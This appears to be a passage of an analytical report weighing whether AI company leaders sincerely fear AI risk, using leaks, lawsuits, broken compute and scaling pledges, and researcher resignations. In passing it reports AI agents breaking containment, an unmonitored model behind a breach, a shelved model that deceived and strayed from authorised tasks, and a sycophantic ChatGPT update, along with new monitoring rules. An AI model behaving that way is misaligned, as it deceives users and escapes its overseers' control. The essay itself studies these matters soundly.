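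Some AI company staff spoke publicly about the general danger. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had posted in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin on the record that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go at full speed. The November sources therefore mostly suggest that staff were saying much the same in private as some of their colleagues said in public. Outsiders lacked the test results for the unreleased models. Companies could have withheld those to conceal them, out of caution about security, or just because they don't normally describe unfinished products.

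Employees at more than one company also told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks. This is hard to reconcile with what Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, observed, which was his impression that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. They could both be right if Marks was thinking of senior researchers and the employees who spoke to Mills were thinking of business leaders. If the complaint is accurate, some executives may sincerely be less worried than their staff, which is a different fault from hiding their fears.

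### How much two dozen sources are worth

The value of having many sources depends on how each one learned what they reported. Suppose a single source is twice as likely to describe widespread alarm if the alarm is widespread as if only a few people feel it. If 24 sources had each judged this independently, the combined likelihood ratio would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If all 24 had heard about the same meeting from the same worried researcher, it would still be about 2. These numbers are invented, and the real sources probably fall somewhere between the two extremes, but the report doesn't include enough information to tell where. Some of the people Mills spoke to worked outside the two companies, so they may have been repeating what employees had told them.

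Retelling makes a story look better supported than it is. *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, 2026) and *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) repeated the September figure within two days, but a reader of all three articles had still heard from only one group of unnamed people. Details can also change in retelling. In the wiki case, Reuters wrote of people "familiar with the matter", while Nolan's summary calls them OpenAI employees. That may be correct, but Reuters' phrase could also cover a contractor or an outside adviser.

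Unnamed sources have been fairly reliable about whether incidents happened. In early August, Reuters' sources said OpenAI had found further cases of agents breaking containment (CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*), and OpenAI published more cases in September. It also confirmed the wiki incident. The sources' claims about how many employees are afraid, or why a lawyer objected to an investigation, are harder to test because no log or disclosure page would record either.

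### What court papers show about chatbots

Lawsuits have produced documents about a more immediate danger, the effect of chatbots on children and vulnerable users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company's automatic moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

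If the number of flags is right, OpenAI had evidence that one user was in danger. But its employees may not have read the messages, just as they had not read the 50 petabytes of agent records. To show that the company knew of the hazard and hid it, the family would need documents in which people at the company discussed the general problem before the user's death and chose not to act or warn users.

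OpenAI has published one example of a warning it overrode. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, then withdrew it within days. In early May it explained that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because other tests and user trials looked good. OpenAI made a bad decision under uncertainty and disclosed it quickly.

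Meta's internal documents come closer to the tobacco pattern. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a Meta rulebook that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages were a mistake and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rulebook, so it is much better evidence of what the company accepted than one employee's email would be.

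New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal Meta messages through discovery in a child-safety lawsuit against the company, and Reuters reported on them in January 2026. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbot characters who were under 18. That March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but managers had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The state alleges that Zuckerberg overruled his safety staff. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking, and according to another message, Zuckerberg wanted sexually explicit conversations blocked for younger teenagers.

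Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in that filing, so the evidence of what he knew still comes from other people's accounts. But these accounts date from the same weeks as the decisions, and Meta can produce the rest of the correspondence if they are misleading. In April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and accounts registered to minors, a spokesperson dismissed the paper's tests as a manufactured and "hypothetical" use of the product. Meta's safety staff had been raising related concerns for more than a year. As with the tobacco memos, someone would still have to show that whoever approved the public statement knew about those concerns.

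## Safety promises compared with what companies did

Meta's chatbot rulebook existed before Reuters asked about it, so anyone can compare it with what the company was saying at the time. A safety promise is harder to check, because when a company makes one, the only thing to compare it with is what the company intends. If the company later breaks the promise, there are three likely explanations: the people who made it never meant to keep it, they changed their minds about whether it was wise, or they still thought it wise but dropped it because competition had made it too hard to keep.

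Even when a company drops a safety promise under competitive pressure, the decision can be evidence of what it privately believes. If a company says its product might kill everyone but gives up a safeguard to avoid falling behind, it either thinks the safeguard would not have helped much or is less afraid than it sounds.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They warned of "human extinction" and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips). Leike tweeted that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating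 ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It was otherwise vague. OpenAI wrote in one sentence that the 20% would go to "this effort", and in another that it would be spread over four years and that many teams would contribute. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody ever explained to the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

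Six sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. When it asked for chips beyond its quarterly budget, the company routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to the article.

In 2026 the New Yorker reported that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, less than the company had promised. Tech Brew repeats the figure and adds that the hardware was the oldest OpenAI had. Researchers believed the company was saving better chips for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

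The New Yorker's percentage isn't directly comparable with the pledge, because it seems to refer to all of OpenAI's compute, which was presumably growing. If the total had doubled since July 2023, 2% of it would equal 4% of the compute the pledge was based on. That is far below 20%, but not far below the 5% a year that would spread the pledge evenly over four years. A figure of 1% or 2% would also fit the schedule that left most of the compute until the fourth year. However, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and reassigned its roughly 25 members.

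Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. Since the pledge mentioned many teams, the company could argue that it was still using the 20% elsewhere, but it would need to publish figures to show this. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that month that safety work should rely on rigorous testing and "empirical understanding". Kahn took this as a move away from theoretical work on future models. That may have been a reasonable change of method, but it doesn't explain why the company had been refusing the team chips before disbanding it.

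An article in Lawfare found two innocent explanations implausible. These were that OpenAI no longer needed the team because it had already learned how to make any AI safe, or because it had realised that it would never build one powerful enough to be a global threat. Both are even less plausible given that in 2026 OpenAI was holding back training runs because it wanted more evidence that its models were aligned.

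The pledge cost OpenAI nothing to make but would have been expensive to keep. The New Yorker described the compute as potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told the magazine that the team "was a pretty effective retention tool", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*. An announcement that helps keep worried researchers in their jobs is useful to a company whether or not its executives share the worry, so this one was weak evidence that OpenAI's executives did.

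### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The promises included red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting on safety. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

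The companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because none of the other five companies scored above 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%.

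Two of the researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If both scorers awarded points about 53% of the time, they would disagree by chance on about 49.8% of the scores, and the formula used in the ExxonMobil study gives

alpha ≈ 1 − (0.244 ÷ 0.498) ≈ 0.51

That study's coders scored 0.85 for agreement. The researchers who scored companies' promises to the White House discussed every disagreement before settling the final scores, and they blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the promises. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to keep a promise to protect children.

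A low score can also mean that a company kept a promise without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company might have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. High scores can be equally misleading. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other actions worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

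OpenAI's first place illustrates this most clearly. It got the point for advancing AI safety research at the end of the year in which it disbanded the Superalignment team. The 20% pledge was not one of the White House commitments, and the researchers had excluded leaks and press reports, the source of nearly all the evidence about the pledge. Excluding them treats the companies alike, but it means the study mostly measures what they are willing to publish. The study also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same without one.

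At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A few more companies signed later. In March 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the roughly twenty signatories, so about eight had missed the deadline. Counting frameworks is more objective than judging whether a company "empowers" its safety staff, but it doesn't test whether companies follow them.

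### Changes to the companies' own safety rules

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The central promise was that if Anthropic's models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards, it would stop training until the safeguards caught up. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

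Anthropic has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals on which it reports its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards, by January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. In February the company had said it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, so the goal was probably not trivial. But Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared success, and missing a goal would not oblige it to stop training.

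By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Anthropic (2026) publishes each version with a marked-up copy showing the changes, so outsiders can see what it has weakened. But a rule that the company can rewrite every month or two does not constrain it much. In October, the company announced that it would also produce a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

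OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. In the April 2025 version, the company stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said it would address persuasion through other policies. It also added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stating this exception in advance is more honest than using competition as an excuse later, but it weakens the promise.

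OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, even if no release is planned. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards to OpenAI's top management, which makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee. Management could reject the group's advice and still be following the framework.

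In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development, as its framework's rule for Critical models required. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework.

The changes OpenAI described after the Hugging Face breach added to its safety rules, though rewriting a rule as soon as it becomes a burden looks suspicious. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model behind the attack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes tighter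 isolation of its research systems and automatic monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is an overstatement because the 20% applies only to the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's computing. The figure is also unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023. Still, monitoring is a continuing expense, and OpenAI would find it hard to charge customers more to cover it.

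On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In November the company brought in outside assessors from METR and three other organisations. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include discussions with employees, so assessors might learn of broken promises before journalists do.

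### Promises kept at a cost

A kept promise is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that the company expected keeping it to hurt its business. OpenAI's slowdown in August is some evidence of this kind. The company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays", but it gives no figure. But its agents had just broken into another company's systems, and customers and regulators would have expected a strong response. A company that wasn't worried about the risk might therefore have done much the same.

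In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a follow-up planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back such a model, because businesses don't want agents that deceive them. It also had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by mid-November, which limited the loss to some weeks of sales and whatever it had spent on the shelved version.

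Even so, this is probably the best evidence of the year that a company's safety standards affected what it sold. Outsiders had little way of knowing that the model had failed its tests, and OpenAI was behind Anthropic at the time. An executive who cared only about revenue could have released the model and promised to fix it later.

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is harder to interpret. The company said the model was so good at hacking that only selected organisations would get it, to repair their software. According to the newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore real, but calling a product too dangerous for ordinary customers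 is also good publicity, and the organisations that received it could become large customers. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed wider sales by about two months.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei had written that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", and here Anthropic did so voluntarily. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its protections against hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause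 applies to releases. It therefore doesn't address the risks of internal use, which Anthropic's spokesperson had acknowledged a week earlier.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause and that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was impressive, or thought it made an expensive accident less likely. Amodei could not have been sure how they would react, so the rise doesn't prove that he expected the pause to cost the company nothing. But the rise makes the pause weak evidence of sacrifice. A longer delay while rivals release better models would be much stronger evidence.

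### Telling the three explanations apart

The three explanations of a broken promise predict different things about when the company stopped keeping it, what staff said about it internally, and how outsiders found out.

| Explanation | Timing | Internal objections | How outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never meant | The company falls short from the start | Staff ask for what it promised and hear that it was never realistic | A leak, a lawsuit or people who leave |
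| Changed their minds | The company keeps the promise until it gets new evidence or new leaders | Staff argue about whether the promise is still a good idea | An announcement that explains what changed |
| Competition made it too costly | The company keeps the promise until a rival catches up or money runs short | Staff agree that the promise is good but argue about the price | An announcement that blames rivals, perhaps offering to resume if they join in |

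A company's conduct tends to show whether it meant a safety promise, but a company can announce a respectable reason for dropping a promise it never meant. The timing is harder to fake, because budgets and training schedules leave records. Internal objections are good evidence when someone wrote them down before the dispute became public.

The 20% pledge looks most like a promise that the company as a whole never meant. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had faced them from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, and none of the sources described a time when the team received its share. Leike complained to Murati, and the New Yorker reports that she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The public learned of the shortfall from journalists after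 the team was gone.

Competition probably contributed, since the chips had other uses that made money. But OpenAI was already short of chips and selling ChatGPT when it made the promise, so this pressure was not new or unexpected. An announced change of mind is the weakest explanation, because OpenAI never said while the team existed that it had reconsidered.

This still doesn't show that anyone lied. Leike and Sutskever wrote the pledge, and Leike's later complaints suggest that he believed it. The people who controlled the chips may have approved a generous round number without working out whether they could deliver it. Philosophers would call that bullshit rather than lying, and Murati's reported remark fits either about equally well. OpenAI's compute budgets from the summer of 2023 would help settle the question. If they included a line for the 20% that was later removed, the company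 meant the promise and gave it up, but if they never had one, the promise was probably empty from the start.

Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training even if competitors continued, and this fits the competition explanation better. The policy stood for 29 months, and the company announced the change itself, published the new text and blamed competitors. In September, Amodei called for every company to slow down together, as one would expect from someone who thinks restraint is worthwhile but too damaging for one company to attempt alone.

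The timing reflects less well on Anthropic. It is not known to have ever halted training because of its promise, so the public never saw it keep the most demanding part. It dropped that part in February, about two months before it announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release widely. A company that never meant to stop would also have waited until the promise was about to become a burden. But such a company would have had less reason to restrict Mythos in April or to pause releases in November, when nobody was forcing it to. Those delays lasted weeks or months, while the old promise could have stopped training indefinitely, so a company could consistently accept the delays and refuse the longer halt.

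Internal objections to the February decision would be the most useful evidence here, but none have become public. Anthropic had less excuse than most companies for being surprised by competition, because its founders had left OpenAI to start a rival. Someone there must have asked in 2023 what would happen if Anthropic stopped and OpenAI did not. A written answer from that year would show whether the company expected to keep its promise anyway.

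## Resignations and what the people who left gave up

An employee who resigns over safety may lose a salary, shares and the goodwill of future employers, just as a company that keeps a safety promise may lose sales or slow down. Several AI researchers have resigned with public warnings since 2023. Resigning makes them more believable than an executive giving a speech to the extent that someone without their fear would have stayed and kept the money.

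### When a sacrifice shows belief

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic for education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his main example, employers cannot tell productive applicants, who are worth 2 to them, from less productive ones, who are worth 1. Getting y units of education costs a less productive person y but a productive person only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive person who gets y* units ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A productive person who does so ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly, even if nobody learns anything useful.

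A resignation can sort worried employees from unworried ones in a similar way. Let c be what it costs to leave with a public warning, and g what anyone would gain by it, such as attention, a new job or funding. Let v be what leaving is worth on top of that to someone who really fears the product, because they can warn people or stop helping to build it. The resignation separates the two kinds of employee when

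g < c < g + v

A resignation is evidence of worry only if the person gives up more by leaving (c) than an unworried person would gain (g), but less than a worried person would gain (g + v). If c is below g, unworried people will resign too, so a resignation isn't evidence of worry. If c is above g + v, even worried people will stay.

Spence's two groups differ in how much they give up to send the signal, whereas worried and unworried employees differ mainly in what they gain by leaving. Worried employees may also give up less, since shares that vest over several years are worth less to someone who expects to be dead by 2030. That would make resignation a more reliable signal of worry, because leaving only has to be expensive for people who aren't worried.

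How much a resignation shows about sincerity depends on what the person expected to lose and gain when deciding, not on what happened afterwards. People also resign because they are exhausted or can't stand their manager, which makes leaving easier even for those who aren't worried about the risk. So when someone gives up a lot to resign, they are more likely to be sincere, but it isn't proof.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

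Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. In his profile on an online forum, he says he left the company after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI".

He expected to lose the shares he had already earned because he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. Resigning alone would not have put them at risk. In a comment under *simeon c's shortform*, a thread on the same forum, he guessed that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later but wasn't sure yet what he would say, and he was a bit scared of media attention. He didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it.

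This is about as close as a real case comes to meeting Spence's condition. He accepted an enormous cost for a freedom he might never use, whereas an employee who wasn't worried would have signed.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his vested shares. After the press reported on the agreements in May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never "clawed back anyone's vested equity", according to Business Insider. The company then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Rodriguez, introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, still says that refusing meant giving up millions of dollars. That better describes the loss he expected than what happened, but his refusal is good evidence because he expected that loss.

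Kokotajlo has also gained a good deal since. He runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, and about a million people visited its scenario *AI 2027* in the first few weeks. He could hardly have counted on that in April 2024. Simeon c, who started the thread, wrote that he might try to raise money to replace a substantial part of the lost equity. Kokotajlo had already left by then, but if people who leave later came to expect such help, leaving would cost them less and so reveal less about them.

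### Others who left between 2024 and 2026

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. He gave no reasons for three days, then wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic.

Leike's sacrifice is hard to measure. He gave up a salary and any unvested shares at OpenAI, but a well-known alignment researcher was sure to get other offers. AI companies also pay partly in shares. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Anthropic's expected valuation is approaching $2 trillion. The company was worth a tiny fraction of that when Leike joined, so the move may have made him much richer, though he couldn't have known it would.

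Leike's resignation is good evidence that he thought OpenAI was careless. It is much weaker evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was, because he then joined a competitor, and someone who thought it indefensible to build advanced AI would not have gone to another company that builds it.

William Saunders worked on the same team and resigned in February 2024, after three years at OpenAI. That September he told a Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. It is unclear what he gave up by leaving.

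Steven Adler left OpenAI after working on safety there for four years. About two months later, in January 2025, he announced his departure and said that the pace of AI development terrified him. Because he had already left, he had less to gain than most from timing the announcement for drama. He has since written about AI safety for a wider public.

Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team resigned in February 2026. He planned to write, study poetry and "become invisible", which rules out most of the selfish reasons for resigning publicly. But the belief he expressed was vague. Gizmodo reports that his letter said the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", with a footnote about a "poly-crisis". Readers can be confident that Sharma meant it, but they learn very little about how dangerous he thought Anthropic's models were. In the same week, a researcher left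 OpenAI for a reason unrelated to extinction, its decision to put adverts in ChatGPT.

Alex Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. But he left Google DeepMind in June 2026 because Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon that, he said, had no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. Whatever he gave up is evidence of how strongly he objected to that contract. He had been willing to work at Google DeepMind until then, so his departure adds little evidence that he means what he says about takeover.

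Turner later added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) saying that Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI scientists, had also left and had thereby honoured a 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons. Turner also said that no public information ties Dean's exit to the Pentagon deal. When someone leaves without stating a reason, they could have left for almost any reason, even if they gave up a great deal to go.

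### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and did not work on safety. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). He had come across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI might threaten humanity, while at school. He therefore knew the argument for years while helping to make models more capable, so it must not have been the only reason he left. He told Mills that he left because of the pressure to win combined with models becoming harder to monitor.

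He also told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before any shares vest. Paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, which would make it about two months. Either way, he left with no Anthropic shares. The headline on Mills's article, that he "gave up his equity", slightly overstates what he gave up, which was the prospect of earning shares.

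His resignation two months before he would have received his first block of shares is still the best evidence of his sincerity. Someone who only wanted to be famous could have waited until November, collected the shares in a company about to go public, and then posted the same messages. Leaving in September made sense for such a person only if the extra attention was worth more than the shares. September was a good time to be heard because the Hugging Face attack was still in the news, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks that public anger about data centres had also prepared the audience. But nobody could have been confident that this attention would fade by November. The value of the shares is not public, so it's impossible to say how much he gave up by leaving early, but it was probably more than someone seeking only fame would have.

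His OpenAI shares complicate this. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. That is true, but he was also accusing OpenAI, which was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. His warning may have made him richer if predictions of doom raise the value of AI companies, as the sales-pitch theory suggests, or poorer if they bring regulation. Anyone who counts those shares as a reason to doubt him is therefore assuming that the sales-pitch theory is at least partly right.

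Coxon gained far more attention than Leike or Sharma had. His first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in its first two days. He had been a "little-known engineer" (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026), and within a month he was a leading voice for regulation. Sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his posts appeared. He clearly planned for publicity, but so would a person who sincerely wanted to warn the world. Going by the earlier resignations, he could reasonably have hoped for a few million views. Critics also alleged links to fellowships funded by safety advocates, but paddo found less evidence for those claims than for his contact with the press.

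Much of what he wrote was about his colleagues. He accused executives of softening their fears for the press, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Some of his colleagues publicly backed him, and Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed.

In the same posts, he made a comparison that most of the coverage left out. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand them but are "locked in a race to get there first". This is hard to reconcile with the claim about everyone building AI, though people can believe something without internalizing it. He had spent most of his three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic, so the people he knew best were those he described as less worried.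 He did not name the frightened executives or say where they worked.

He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, yet he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He must therefore have meant that taking part in the race was itself irresponsible, not that he had seen Anthropic break a rule. The admission makes him easier to believe, since a man willing to invent a scandal would have done so here, but he also revealed less than the word "whistleblower" in the headline suggests.

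On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path. He appeared voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Turner were subpoenaed, so only his appearance can count as a further choice to speak out. He also made claims that the companies could verify, saying that AI now writes most of their code and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore".

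### What each of them lost, kept and gained

| Person | Lost, or expected to lose | Kept | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | Salary; the rest is unclear | Unclear | A Senate hearing |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Salary; expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth | Apparently all his vested shares | Freedom to criticise; later a new organisation and a large audience |
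| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Salary, any unvested shares and the leadership of a team | Probably his vested shares | 6.1 million views; a job at Anthropic |
| Adler, OpenAI, late 2024 | Salary; the rest is unclear | Unclear | An audience for his writing |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Salary; the rest is unclear | Unclear | About a million views, though he planned to disappear |
| Turner, Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Salary; the rest is unclear | Unclear | Attention for his essay and testimony |
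| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Salary and a first block of shares two months away | OpenAI shares | 169 million views in five days; a leading part in the campaign for regulation |

Kokotajlo's resignation is the strongest signal of the seven, and Coxon's is probably next. Leike's is fairly weak if judged only by what he gave up. Too little is known about what the other four gave up to say much about their resignations, but a sentence or two from each of them about their shares would settle it.

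### Beliefs, hearsay and facts

A resignation that involves a large sacrifice is better evidence of what the person leaving believes than of what their colleagues believe. Coxon's sacrifice makes it unlikely that he invented his conversations with frightened executives, but he could have misread them. People who are afraid tend to confide in each other, and a remark made late at night after a bad test result may not be the speaker's settled opinion.

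Jeffrey Wigand, the tobacco whistleblower, disclosed facts about Brown & Williamson, such as its use of ammonia. The company had already dismissed him, so his sacrifice was being sued for speaking. People could check what he said about ammonia against the industry's documents, without estimating how much he had suffered.

Most AI resignation statements reveal little inside information, though there are exceptions. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which other former staff later confirmed to journalists. Saunders told the Senate that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed its security controls and stolen its most advanced models. His disclosure is the closest of these to Wigand's because it describes a danger that OpenAI could have known about and outsiders could not.

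Turner gave the most detailed account of how a company made a decision. He told the council that he sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures for the Pentagon deal. Turner said Hassabis passed the proposal to two policy executives "who never finished evaluating it", and that Google signed the deal in the meantime. Google's internal emails should show whether this is accurate. His essay is harder to check because he declined to quote private conversations without permission, and he told readers that they "can't verify my characterizations" and should weight them accordingly.

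One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines the city recovers from AI companies whose violations they report, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). In Spence's terms this would raise g, so coming forward would by itself be weaker evidence of a whistleblower's sincerity. The bill could still be worthwhile, because the reward depends on a fine, and a fine depends on a violation that somebody can establish. It would therefore pay for facts like Wigand's but not for a report that one's colleagues are scared.

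### Rich leavers, mistaken leavers and people who stay

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He was 75 and could afford to leave. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Such departures may still be evidence that people mean what they say about risk, even when those leaving give up little money.

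But the condition is that c must exceed g, and a rich and famous person may have almost nothing to gain either. Hinton did not need a new job, and he already had as much attention as most scientists could want. A small sacrifice can be enough if the gain is even smaller, but outsiders can't easily tell which is bigger when both are small. Hinton's sincerity is easier to defend from his long record of saying what he thinks than from what he gave up.

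People who make sacrifices for a sincere belief can still be wrong. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. He doesn't name the engineer, so the story is only an illustration, but the prediction was far too early. Giving something up may even make a mistake harder to correct, because a person who has walked away from a fortune over a belief has a strong reason not to decide later that it was wrong.

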